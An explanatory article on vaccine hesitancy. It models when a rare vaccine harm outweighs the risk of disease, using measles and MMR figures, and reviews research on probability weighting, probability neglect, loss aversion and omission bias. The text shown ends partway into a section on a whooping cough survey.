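# Vaccine hesitancy and the weighing of rare harms against disease risk

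## Comparing a rare vaccine harm with the risk of a disease

Vaccine hesitancy is reluctance or refusal to accept an available vaccine for oneself or one's child. Some researchers, including Guo, Peng and Wei (2025) in *Vaccination for adults and their children*, also count parents who accept a vaccine late. The decision is unusual because a healthy person makes it and both options carry a risk. A vaccine very rarely injures someone who receives it. The disease injures a much larger share of the people who catch it, but an unvaccinated person may never catch it. People who refuse may misjudge these risks or disbelieve the official figures. It is also possible that they have the figures right and that refusal leaves them, personally, a little safer.

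### How common hesitancy is

Most American parents vaccinate their children. KFF (2025), a health-policy research organisation, and *The Washington Post* interviewed more than 2,700 parents in the summer of 2025. They found that 16% had at some time skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and Covid-19. Only 6% called themselves anti-vaccine. Another 45% placed themselves "somewhere in the middle", yet 78% of that group had kept their children up to date. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine, 67% gave worry about side effects as a major reason, and 51% said that not all the recommended vaccines were necessary. Cost was a major reason for 5%.

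According to *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated 2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 92.4% of kindergartners had completed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in the 2025–26 school year, down from 95.2% in 2019–20. Exemptions from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a single year. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of a full MMR course, though some have surely had the injections and lack the paperwork.

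Low coverage elsewhere often has causes other than hesitancy, such as a lack of access to clinics. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) estimates that 13.5 million infants received no vaccine in 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children* lists conflict, weak institutions and fast-growing populations among the obstacles in the countries with the most unvaccinated children.

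The extent of vaccine scepticism in the United States is disputed. In spring 2026 a Politico poll led to headlines that scepticism had become normal. *Vaccine skepticism now the norm for many Americans*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, CIDRAP, reported that 46% of respondents chose the statement that the facts on vaccines are still up for debate and that enforcing uptake is damaging, while 39% chose the statement that the science is clear and that questioning it is damaging. In *Do not trust headlines claiming that vaccine skepticism is widespread*, the paediatrician David Higgins (2026) objected that the pollsters had combined four separate beliefs into one choice. A parent who trusts vaccines, has vaccinated their children and dislikes mandates agrees with half of each answer. Only 10% of respondents in the same poll picked the most sceptical position on offer,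 and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey two months earlier, 84% of Americans said that vaccines such as MMR are safe for children.

Higgins is right about the question, and the 46% should not count as a measure of refusal. But the erosion is real, as Higgins also accepts. In October 2026, KFF (2026) found that about half of parents wrongly believe children are healthier when their vaccines are spaced out, up from 41% in the 2025 survey. Researchers usually call someone a vaccine sceptic if they score high on a questionnaire of negative attitudes to vaccines or say outright that they oppose vaccination, so the number of sceptics depends heavily on the questionnaire.

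### The break-even chance of infection

The comparison needs four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that an unvaccinated person catches the disease, and *d* the chance that an infected person suffers some serious harm. Let *e* be the vaccine's effectiveness, the share of infections it prevents, and *v* the chance that the vaccine causes a harm of equal severity.

Without the vaccine, a person's risk is *q* × *d*. With it, the risk is *q* × (1 − *e*) × *d*, for the infections the vaccine fails to stop, plus *v*. Vaccination therefore lowers the total risk when

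*q* × *e* × *d* > *v*, or equivalently *q* > *v* / (*e* × *d*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even chance of infection. Suppose a vaccine is 97% effective and seriously harms 1 person in a million, while the disease does equal harm to 1 in 1,000 of those infected. The break-even chance is then 0.000001 / (0.97 × 0.001), or about 1 in 970. People with a higher chance of infection are safer with the vaccine, and people with a lower chance are safer without it, if we count only this harm and their own risk. Comparing "one in a million" with "one in a thousand" is not enough to settle the choice because it leaves out *q*, the chance of infection.

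*q* has to cover the whole period of protection, because the recipient runs the vaccine's risk once but exposure to the disease recurs every year. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 500 over twenty years. Speakers at a 1997 workshop on vaccine risk, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Risk Communication and Vaccination* (1997), said that people commonly underestimate how risk accumulates with repeated exposure. The harms on the two sides are also seldom equally bad, so each needs a weight for its severity, which cannot be derived from frequencies. Two parents can agree on every frequency but differ over how bad a seizure is, and so reach different break-even points without either being wrong about the facts.

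A cautious person may fear either the infection or the injection, so caution alone does not determine whether someone will accept a vaccine. Guo and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which more risk-averse people were more likely to take a flu vaccine, and an American one in which people with a higher tolerance for financial risk were more willing to take flu and Covid-19 vaccines. In a formal model they cite, the effect of risk aversion depends on which of the two risks seems greater to the person deciding.

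### Measles and the MMR vaccine

Published figures make this comparison possible for measles. CDC's *Measles Symptoms and Complications*, updated in August 2026, reports that about 1 in 1,000 children with measles develops encephalitis, a swelling of the brain that can leave a child deaf or intellectually disabled. Between 1 and 3 in 1,000 die. About 1 in 5 unvaccinated people who catch measles in the United States is hospitalized. In the 1989–91 resurgence, 7 to 11 of every 100,000 people infected were at risk of a fatal brain disease that appears years after recovery.

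Deaths in the current American measles epidemic are consistent with the estimated death rate. The country had 6,943 confirmed cases in 2026 by 3 December, according to Parkinson (2026) in *Measles Update*. The CDC had confirmed 12 deaths and state health departments at least 15, or roughly 1.7 to 2.2 per 1,000 cases. Hospital stays have been rarer than the official estimate, at 775, or 11% of cases, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026).

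Effectiveness is the quantity that causes the least difficulty. The CDC estimates it at 97% after two doses and 93% after one, and using 93% instead of 97% in the example above changes the break-even chance only from 1 in 970 to 1 in 930.

The vaccine's own risk is much harder to estimate. Partners4Kids' *VIS—MMR Vaccine (Measles, Mumps, and Rubella)*, a copy of the CDC's 2012 leaflet for parents, lists a seizure caused by fever after about 1 in 3,000 doses, a temporary fall in blood platelets after 1 in 30,000, and a serious allergic reaction after fewer than 1 in a million. The World Health Organization's *MMR vaccine rates information sheet* gives a rate of 3.5 to 10 per million for anaphylaxis, the most severe allergic reaction, so the two official estimates differ by as much as tenfold. The 2012 leaflet gives no rate for the harms that parents dread most, such as permanent brain damage.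 These have been reported, but so rarely that it is hard to tell whether the vaccine caused them.

The table uses an effectiveness of 97%, which belongs to the two-dose course, and so it counts the allergic reactions over both doses.

| Harm from the vaccine | Harm from measles | Break-even chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Serious allergic reaction, 2 per million (2012 leaflet, upper limit) | Encephalitis, 1 in 1,000 cases | 1 in 485 |
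| Anaphylaxis, 20 per million (WHO, upper figure) | Encephalitis, 1 in 1,000 cases | 1 in 49 |
| Seizure with fever, 1 in 3,000 | Hospital stay, 1 in 5 unvaccinated cases | 1 in 580 |

The comparisons in all three rows are biased towards refusing the vaccine. Doctors can usually treat an allergic reaction on the spot, whereas encephalitis can disable a child for life. A seizure with fever is generally less serious than a hospital stay with measles. The table also leaves out deaths from measles and the vaccine's protection against mumps and rubella.

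A first estimate of *q* is 1 in 49,000 for the year, based on 6,943 cases among about 340 million Americans. That average is nearly useless to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, because most Americans are immune. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or of unknown status. If 7.6% of the whole population were unvaccinated, the same share as kindergartners without a vaccination record, the chance for an unvaccinated person would be around 1 in 3,800 for the year. Over 18 years at the 2026 rate, it would be about 1 in 210. This is a crude estimate and probably a low one, since many older adults are immune from childhood infection and some children without records have had the vaccine. It is still well above two of the three break-even points, but below the third, 1 in 49, which applies if a treatable reaction is considered as bad as a swelling of the brain.

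### Relying on other people's vaccination

The result changes when measles is rare. In 2025 the United States had 2,289 cases, about a third of the 2026 figure. Eighteen years at that rate would give an unvaccinated child about a 1 in 650 chance of infection, slightly below the break-even points of 1 in 485 and 1 in 580. Counting measles deaths as well as encephalitis cases would make the comparison favour the vaccine again. But in a town that has had no cases for years, the chance of infection is lower still, and a parent who considers only their own child can be right that refusing the vaccine carries less risk.

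Where vaccination is common, an unvaccinated child's chance of catching measles is low because other people are vaccinated. Measles infects up to 90% of non-immune people who come close to a patient, according to the US National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID), so the child's risk depends almost entirely on whether they meet a case. Suppose one patient would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity. Once 14 in 15 people are immune, each case leads on average to one more, and beyond that point outbreaks die out. With a vaccine that is 97% effective, reaching that level takes about 96% coverage. At kindergartners' present coverage of 92.4%, each case among them would infect about 1.6 others, and outbreaks would grow.

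Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from protection that others provide. High vaccine coverage pushes *q* below the break-even point, so refusing becomes the better choice for an individual. If enough people refuse, *q* rises until vaccination is the better choice again. A population of purely self-interested, well-informed people would hover around the point where *q* equals *v* / (*e* × *d*) and would never eliminate the disease. Others would bear some of the harm, including people who had no choice about vaccination. Wisconsin's measles deaths in 2026 include a baby with congenital measles, an infection passed on by the mother.

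A health agency therefore uses a different *q* from the one a parent faces. Health Desk argues that measles vaccines prevent far more cases of a platelet disorder than they cause, because measles causes the disorder too. This argument compares today with a world without the vaccine. In the decade before the vaccine was introduced, measles put nearly 50,000 Americans in hospital each year. The argument is sound for the vaccination programme as a whole, but it may not hold for vaccinating one more child in a town where almost everyone is immune.

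It is unclear how many refusers reason this way. Guo and colleagues cite work in which information about high coverage led some people to free-ride, and a laboratory game in which participants who cared more about others were more willing to vaccinate. They also cite a study in which only 11.3% of parents linked herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to everyone, to their own decision. A parent who skips a vaccine because the disease seems remote can benefit from herd immunity without thinking about it. According to YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026), few Americans worry that measles will affect their own family, even in the worst year for measles since 1991.

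Some of them are wrong to be so confident, because refusers often live near one another. In the 2025 KFF survey, 46% of parents who had homeschooled a child had skipped or delayed a vaccine, compared with 12% of those who never had. Todd County accounts for most of Minnesota's 245 cases. A family whose friends also refuse faces a far higher *q* than the national figure, so free-riding fails where it is most common.

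### Estimated chances and felt risk

So far *q*, *d* and *v* have been facts about the world. A base rate is a fact of this kind, and it is how often an event happens in the whole group concerned, for example 20 cases per million doses. A subjective probability is one person's estimate of how likely the event is, and it may be far from the base rate. Perceived risk is how risky something seems overall, which depends on its likelihood, its severity and the person's feelings about it.

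Two parents may both put the chance of a serious vaccine injury at one in a million, yet one may worry about it much more than the other. Their subjective probabilities are the same, but their perceived risks differ. The Institute of Medicine's speakers explained part of this difference by saying that people accept natural, voluntary and familiar risks more readily than man-made, imposed or unfamiliar ones. Measles is natural, whereas an injection that a school requires is man-made and not entirely voluntary.

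A survey answer that a vaccine is "very risky" does not show that the respondent has misjudged the probability of harm. They may know the correct probability and find the outcome horrifying, in which case repeating the base rate would not correct any mistake. People may also know the probability but choose as if it were larger, which is called probability weighting, or barely consider it, which is called probability neglect.

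### Three asymmetries

The claim that hesitant parents give vaccine risks too much weight can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A person may count a harm from the vaccine more heavily than an equal harm from the disease. One proposed source is omission bias, the preference for a harmful failure to act over a less harmful act. In the formula, this person multiplies *v* by some number above one. If a vaccine injury counts three times as much as the same injury from measles, the break-even chance in the worked example rises from 1 in 970 to about 1 in 320. Vaccinators and refusers might both do this, in which case it could not explain why they choose differently.

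It may instead mean that sceptics differ from other people, either because they multiply *v* by a larger number or because they believe different numbers. In the 2025 KFF survey, parents who had skipped or delayed vaccines were far more likely than those who had kept their children up to date to believe false claims, such as that the MMR vaccine can cause autism. A parent who thinks that the vaccine seriously harms 1 child in 10,000 has a break-even chance of infection of about 1 in 10, and will refuse even when weighing the risks without bias. Distrust of the agencies that publish the figures is enough to produce such an estimate.

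Finally, bad news may change people's estimates of risk more than good news does. Suppose a parent starts from one injury per million doses, hears of an injured child and raises the estimate to five, then reads equally strong evidence that the vaccine was not the cause and lowers it only to four. Each round of alarm and correction would leave the parent's estimate of *v* higher than before. A survey that asks for the estimate only once cannot detect this asymmetry, because it lies in how the estimate changes. It could affect sceptics and enthusiasts equally, and even people who weigh vaccine harms and disease harms equally.

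## Electric shocks and lost money: how people treat small chances of a dreaded outcome

A parent who accepts that a vaccine seriously harms one child in a million may still refuse it because of that risk. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices mostly with money, and sometimes with pain, illness or pleasure. The two main explanations they give for why a tiny chance can matter so much are probability weighting and probability neglect. Someone who weights probabilities would still worry less about a one-in-ten-million risk than a one-in-a-million risk, while someone who neglects them would worry roughly as much about one as the other. A single refusal fits either explanation, so researchers have to vary the probability and see whether the choice changes.

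### A kiss, a shock and a $20 penalty

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people whether they would rather have $50 or a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those who imagined they would certainly get their choice, 35% picked the kiss, compared with 70% of those who imagined only a 1% chance of getting it. They argued that a prize that stirs strong feelings keeps much of its appeal when it becomes unlikely, whereas money does not.

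They tested the same idea on an unpleasant outcome. Some participants said how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Others answered the same question about a $20 penalty. Each person considered only one probability, either 1%, 99% or 100%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports the median answers in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

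| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people offered to avoid the penalty rose eighteenfold, while the amount they offered to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If people would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock and simply multiplied by the probability, they would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but they offered $7.

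These answers were hypothetical, and a person who hears only "1%" has nothing to compare it with. People may also have offered the $7 to avoid an unpleasant wait. Sunstein cites experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. The strength of the shock affected their bodily arousal, but its probability did not. If a 1% chance makes the wait almost as unpleasant as a 99% chance, it is reasonable to pay to avoid it. Similarly, a parent who expects weeks of anxiety after an injection can reasonably count that anxiety as a harm.

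The kiss experiment did not replicate when Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychological findings, ran it again with 7,218 people. This time 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. If the two original groups were the same size, the 2001 result depended on the choices of about seven people. Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment, but that experiment's result now needs support from other evidence.

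### Probability weighting

The best-known account of how people treat probabilities is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The traditional theory of rational choice multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory puts a decision weight, w(p), in place of the probability p. In the 1992 version the weight is

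w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values make small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. The weight affects the person's choice but not their subjective probability.

*A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) gives Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for hypothetical money losses as 0.69. With the weighting formula w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), a vaccine harm that strikes 20 people in a million (p = 0.00002) gets a weight of about 0.00057. A person with this γ chooses as if the harm struck about 570 people in a million, 29 times the true number. The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks, from fourfold at 1 in 100 to about eightfold at 1 in 1,000 and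 72-fold at one in a million.

The formula also explains why people value certainty. With γ at 0.69, removing a 1% risk reduces the weight about two and a half times as much as cutting a risk from 4% to 3%. Refusing a vaccine removes the risk of its side effects, while accepting it only makes the disease less likely, so a preference for certainty could favour refusal.

The results of the shock experiment are hard to fit with this curve. The formula's denominator is the same for 1% and 99%, so the weight of a 99% chance is 99^γ times the weight of a 1% chance. With γ at 0.69, that ratio is 24, not far from the eighteenfold rise for the $20 penalty. Fitting the shock answers would require a γ of about 0.08, and at values that low the curve no longer rises steadily with probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the curve bends more sharply for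 emotional outcomes than for money, whereas prospect theory had assumed one curve for every kind of outcome.

Berns and colleagues found no such difference when the shocks were real. They put 37 people in a brain scanner, attached electrodes to one foot and measured the strongest shock each person could bear. In 120 trials, a pie chart showed participants the strength and probability of a shock, which they then did or did not receive. In another 60 trials, they chose between a weaker, likelier shock and a stronger, less likely one. The median γ was 0.685, almost the same as for money.

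So pain does not by itself stop people from using probabilities. But these participants had learned what the shocks felt like, and people often treat risks they have experienced differently from risks they have only read about. The smallest probability they faced was 1 in 6, so the experiment is weak evidence about how parents weigh a rare injury they can only imagine.

### Probabilities far below 1%

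The figure of 570 in a million comes from extrapolating the curve well beyond the choices that researchers fitted it to. Even *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015), which deliberately included very small probabilities, went no lower than 0.3%, which is 150 times as large as 20 in a million. That far outside the fitted range, the result depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.8, 20 in a million becomes about 170, and if γ is 0.6, it becomes about 1,500. Individuals differ by at least that much, with a standard deviation in γ of 0.22 among the 37 people in the scanner.

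The smooth shape of the weighting function may also be wrong. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people were willing to pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. With γ at 0.69, the function gives the largest of these risks 24 times the weight of the smallest. In other insurance experiments, people split into two groups. Those for whom the risk fell below some threshold treated it as zero and would pay little or nothing, while the rest would pay far more than the expected loss. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

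One person may therefore give a rare vaccine harm zero weight, while another may give it a weight of several thousand in a million. An average across such people could be near 570 in a million without matching either person's weight.

### Loss aversion

In prospect theory, people also judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their present situation. Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, by a factor called λ (lambda). Someone whose λ is 2 would turn down a coin toss that pays $15 or costs $10, because the possible loss counts as $20.

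A side effect is a loss from present good health. If a parent sees protection against disease as a gain, loss aversion puts extra weight on the vaccine's harm and raises the break-even chance of infection. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), that chance doubles. But a parent can just as well see measles as a threatened loss. Both harms then carry the same λ, which cancels out, so loss aversion doesn't affect the choice. Its role in vaccine refusal therefore depends on the parent's reference point, which nobody can observe directly.

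Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, define loss aversion in the first of these ways, treating side effects as losses and benefits as gains. Side-effect aversion is a useful name for what happens when loss aversion, probability weighting or both make a vaccine's possible harms outweigh its benefits in a person's judgment.

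People also differ in how loss averse they are. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people who felt good about their reference point were frequently loss averse, while people who felt bad about it often sought gains instead. Extrapolating from this general research on risky choice suggests that the parent of a healthy baby in a year with little disease should be more loss averse than a parent whose town has a measles outbreak.

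### Sunstein's account of probability neglect

Sunstein argues that when an outcome frightens people, they focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. They may still estimate its probability correctly. This differs from the availability heuristic, in which people judge an outcome more likely because examples come easily to mind. Sunstein draws on *Risk as feelings* (2001) by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it.

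One of the studies Sunstein cites compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas. People felt much more threatened by the nuclear waste, even when they read about the same level of risk. Outrage over the waste affected how threatened they felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The tenfold rise in risk raised the average amount they would pay from $71 to $194 with the plain description, and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not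 statistically significant. Because students who read the gruesome version would still pay more to remove the larger risk, the results fit a weak response to small probabilities better than outright neglect.

Sunstein argues that neglecting probability can make people ignore a risk as well as overreact to one. People sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and they give no thought to risks in the safe category. Many parents put measles in that category, since it has been rare for most of their lives. A parent who neglects probability could then give full attention to a one-in-a-million injury from the vaccine and none to a larger risk from the disease.

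He calls neglect "quasi-rational" because nobody can fully justify treating a 1% chance as nearly the same as a 99% chance. But he makes an exception for people who cannot assign a probability, for whom it may be sensible to guard against the worst case. A parent who thinks that officials conceal vaccine injuries has no figure to rely on, so what looks like neglect may be a reasonable response. The exception does not excuse a parent who accepts the published rates and ignores them.

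Conflicting information may add to the problem. In an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, participants received different risk estimates from government and industry, and they gave more weight to the higher one whichever source it came from. Sunstein suspects that any information about a danger, even reassuring information, makes people think about the worst case. If he is right, a public argument about a vaccine could raise fear of it even when the reassuring side has the better evidence.

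### Choosing between medicines

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) studied a decision closer to vaccination than paying to avoid a shock. They asked 40 students at the University of Basel to imagine an illness that two drugs would treat equally well. One drug was certain to cause a side effect, such as fever or insomnia, and the students said how much extra they would pay for the one without it. The researchers used these prices to build matching pairs of problems for each student.

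Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. In the medicine problem, the student chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and a drug with a 10% chance of insomnia. In the money problem, the student chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 3 francs for the first option and 2.50 for the second, so someone who weighs losses this way takes the second. Someone who ignores the probabilities takes the first, because its worst outcome is less bad. Decision theorists call choosing this way the minimax rule.

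The students switched preference between matching problems 46% of the time. With money, 60% of them chose in line with the multiplied figures and 5% in line with minimax, compared with 30% and 45% with medicines. Pachur and colleagues repeated the study with 96 students and found a larger shift, with minimax fitting the choices of 21% for money and 76% for medicines. A version with pleasant outcomes, such as a hotel room with a sea view, also led more people to ignore the probabilities, but the shift was smaller than in the repeat study.

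In the repeat study, the students had to click on boxes to see the probabilities and the outcomes. With money, they opened the two kinds about equally often, 5.5 and 5.6 times per problem. With medicines, they opened the side effects 4.5 times and their probabilities 4.0 times, yet most of the students seem to have chosen without using the probabilities. This neglect of probability does not come from a lack of information, and a clearer leaflet might not correct it.

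A model that multiplies by the exact probability is easy to outperform, however, because it doesn't allow for probability weighting. When Pachur and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and compared minimax with prospect theory, which does allow for it, neither was clearly better for medicines. Pooling also hides differences between people. If some ignore probabilities and others use them normally, the group seems to have a sharply bent weighting curve that fits none of its members.

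Suter and colleagues therefore tested the two explanations person by person. They gave 82 students 44 medicine problems and 44 money problems, with probabilities set so that prospect theory and minimax would often predict opposite choices. With money, prospect theory best described the choices of 95% of the students who saw no price information, and minimax was best for none of them. With medicines, minimax was best for 31% and prospect theory for 29%. Neither did better than guessing for the other 40%.

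People might find it hard to combine a side effect with a probability because the side effect has no number attached. So Suter and colleagues showed half the students their own price beside each side effect. The results hardly changed, with 22.5% following minimax and 32.5% prospect theory. Strength of feeling also seems to matter within each type of problem. Choices were less sensitive to probability for more upsetting side effects than for milder ones, and for large money losses than for small ones.

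On this evidence, a substantial minority of people ignore the probabilities of side effects, about as many weight them, and the rest do something else. Some may have guessed, and others may have put unreliable prices on the side effects. Prospect theory can also fit the choices of people who use simple rules, so a good fit does not prove that anyone was weighting probabilities. The participants in these two studies were mostly students, all of them were choosing imaginary drugs, and none was deciding for a child.

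### A one-in-a-million vaccine harm

Suppose a vaccine would prevent a 1% chance of a week's illness but carries a small chance of a serious injury. The table shows how a person would weigh that injury under each explanation. The last column shows how many times worse than the illness a one-in-a-million injury must be before the person refuses the vaccine. The third row uses Suter and colleagues' average curve for medicines, w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), with γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58. Because δ raises or lowers all the weights, this γ is not comparable with 0.69. Both curves are used here far outside the range of the experiments, so the figures are only illustrations.

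| How the person treats the probability | 1 in a million counts as | 1 in 10,000 counts as | How much worse the injury must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 1 in a million | 100 in a million | 10,000 times |
| Weighting, as for money losses | 72 in a million | about 1,700 in a million | about 550 times |
| Strong weighting, as for medicines | about 48,000 in a million | about 200,000 in a million | about 11 times |
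| Neglect | a certainty | a certainty | any amount |

Under either strong weighting or neglect, parents would refuse a vaccine over most injuries they consider serious, so it would be hard to tell the two apart with a survey that describes only one vaccine. If the injury were 100 times as common, it would count about four times as much under strong weighting but no more under neglect.

Unlike neglect, weighting cannot reverse the choice when the vaccine's harm and the disease's harm are equally bad, because the larger probability still gets the larger weight. On this account, a parent who accepts that measles is more likely than the vaccine to leave their own child with brain damage would still vaccinate. If that parent refuses, they must either weigh the two harms differently, through loss aversion or a particular dread of harm from the injection, or not really believe the figures.

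Neglecting probability does not guarantee refusal either. Minimax gives a tie when both options have the same worst outcome. A parent refuses if they treat the vaccine's harm as certain and the disease as no threat. Fuławka and colleagues, who measured neglect in decisions about Covid-19 vaccines, point out that people who ignore a probability usually treat the outcome as certain, but could in principle treat it as impossible.

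The two explanations also imply different responses to corrected figures. A parent who weights probabilities as people do for money would give an injury 24 times less weight after learning that it happens once in a million doses rather than once in 10,000. A parent who neglects probability would not respond unless the risk fell to zero, which no health agency can promise.

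## A hypothetical flu vaccine: harm from acting and harm from not acting

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron reported that some people would refuse a vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease does. Probability weighting alone cannot explain this refusal. Ritov and Baron attributed it to omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Other researchers have since disputed how many people have this preference and whether it is a mistake.

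### Ten deaths from flu

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic among children under three. One child in 10 catches the flu and 1 in 100 of those dies, so the flu kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents the flu completely but may have fatal side effects. Respondents imagined having a one-year-old and ticked every death rate among vaccinated children at which they would vaccinate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000. They also said at which rates they would support a law requiring vaccination.

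Both harms are deaths, so people don't have to compare different kinds of harm. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate up to 9, and has no reason to prefer either option at 10. About 20 people answered several versions of the question, and the table gives the average of the highest rates they accepted.

| What respondents read | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.5 | 5.8 |
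| Only 1% of children can die from the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only 1% can die from the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Only 1% can die from each, not necessarily the same children | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Only the 1% with a high level of some body chemical can die from the vaccine | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine kills by giving the child flu | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, and the child dies of flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

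In the basic case, people on average treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as 1.8 deaths from the flu. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, recalled that most respondents in one of the 1990 experiments had stopped well below 9. These reluctant respondents accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Loss aversion might explain a limit of 5, but it can explain a limit of zero only if people give no weight to the lives saved.

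It is hard to tell from the 1990 paper how common this reluctance was. Ritov and Baron wrote in the introduction that most of their respondents showed no bias but a substantial minority did. This is hard to reconcile with their later summary, although the two statements may refer to different experiments.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that people are bothered by causing the death. Ten respondents accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed than when it had side effects, and only one did the opposite. An earlier experiment also supports this, since people's reluctance fell sharply when they read that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

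Even so, the average for a vaccine that sometimes fails but hurts nobody was 7.1. If 9 is the neutral answer, that is 1.9 short, compared with 3.5 in the basic case, so more than half of the shortfall remains when the vaccine does no harm. Some people may want a clear benefit before they bother with an injection, and others may have used the scale loosely. The scale also stopped at 10, so nobody could show a willingness to vaccinate at a higher risk than the flu's, and careless answers could mostly only lower the average.

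### Risk groups and missing information

In the third row of the table, 100 children in every 10,000 are susceptible to death from the vaccine and the rest are safe. Parents have no test to tell them which group their child is in. The respondent still chooses the highest overall death rate they would accept, and a child picked at random still faces that rate, so the existence of the risk group should make no difference to the answer.

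It made people more reluctant. Twelve lowered the rate they would accept and two raised it. When told that a body chemical caused the susceptibility, which gave parents something more definite to wonder about, ten people lowered their answers further and nobody raised them. Mentioning a risk group for the flu had no clear effect.

Ritov and Baron considered two reasons this reaction might be sensible. One was that people might suspect a determined parent could get the child tested. So they told 22 new respondents that a test existed but worked only at birth and had not been available when their child was born. Eight still accepted a lower rate when there was a risk group, and one accepted a higher rate.

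Another experiment tested whether people also assume the worst, that their own child is one of the susceptible ones. Forty people said how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. Suppose the vaccine kills 100 children in 100,000. If all of them come from a susceptible group of 1,000, a child in that group has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, 100 times the average risk. In a susceptible group of 10,000, the chance falls to 1 in 100, or 10 times the average. Anyone who assumed the worst would find the vaccine much more frightening when the group was small, but the group's size made no significant difference to the answers.

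In that experiment, respondents on average would accept a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000 only if the flu killed at least 2,584. With 40 respondents, a single answer of 100,000 would add 2,500 to the average, so one person who would never vaccinate could account for nearly all of it.

Ritov and Baron concluded that the risk group affected parents' decisions by making the risk seem ambiguous. A risk is ambiguous when people do not know its size, and most people dislike that. In a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. Ritov and Baron's explanation, which Baron had proposed earlier with Deborah Frisch, is that people notice missing information and want it before they act. In the vaccine scenario, parents knew the exact size of the risk, but mentioning a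 fact they could not learn was enough to hold them back.

Finding out more before acting is usually wise. Waiting is a mistake when the information will never come, but real parents are seldom in that position. They may hope that research will identify the susceptible children, so waiting has a benefit, though a child could catch the disease in the meantime. *Mapping the Cognitive Biases Related to Vaccination* lists ambiguity aversion, here a preference for a known risk from the disease over a less clear one from the vaccine, among the possible causes of hesitancy. That preference may be defensible with a new vaccine, since a very rare harm may not have shown up yet and the true risk is more likely to exceed the early estimate than to fall far below it.

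### The whooping cough survey

Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for omission bias among people deciding about a real vaccine, the one against pertussis, or whooping cough. Parents at the time worried that this vaccine could damage the brain. Ritov and Baron (1990) put the rate of serious permanent injury at 1 in 310,000 doses and described the damage whooping cough had once done to infants as far greater.

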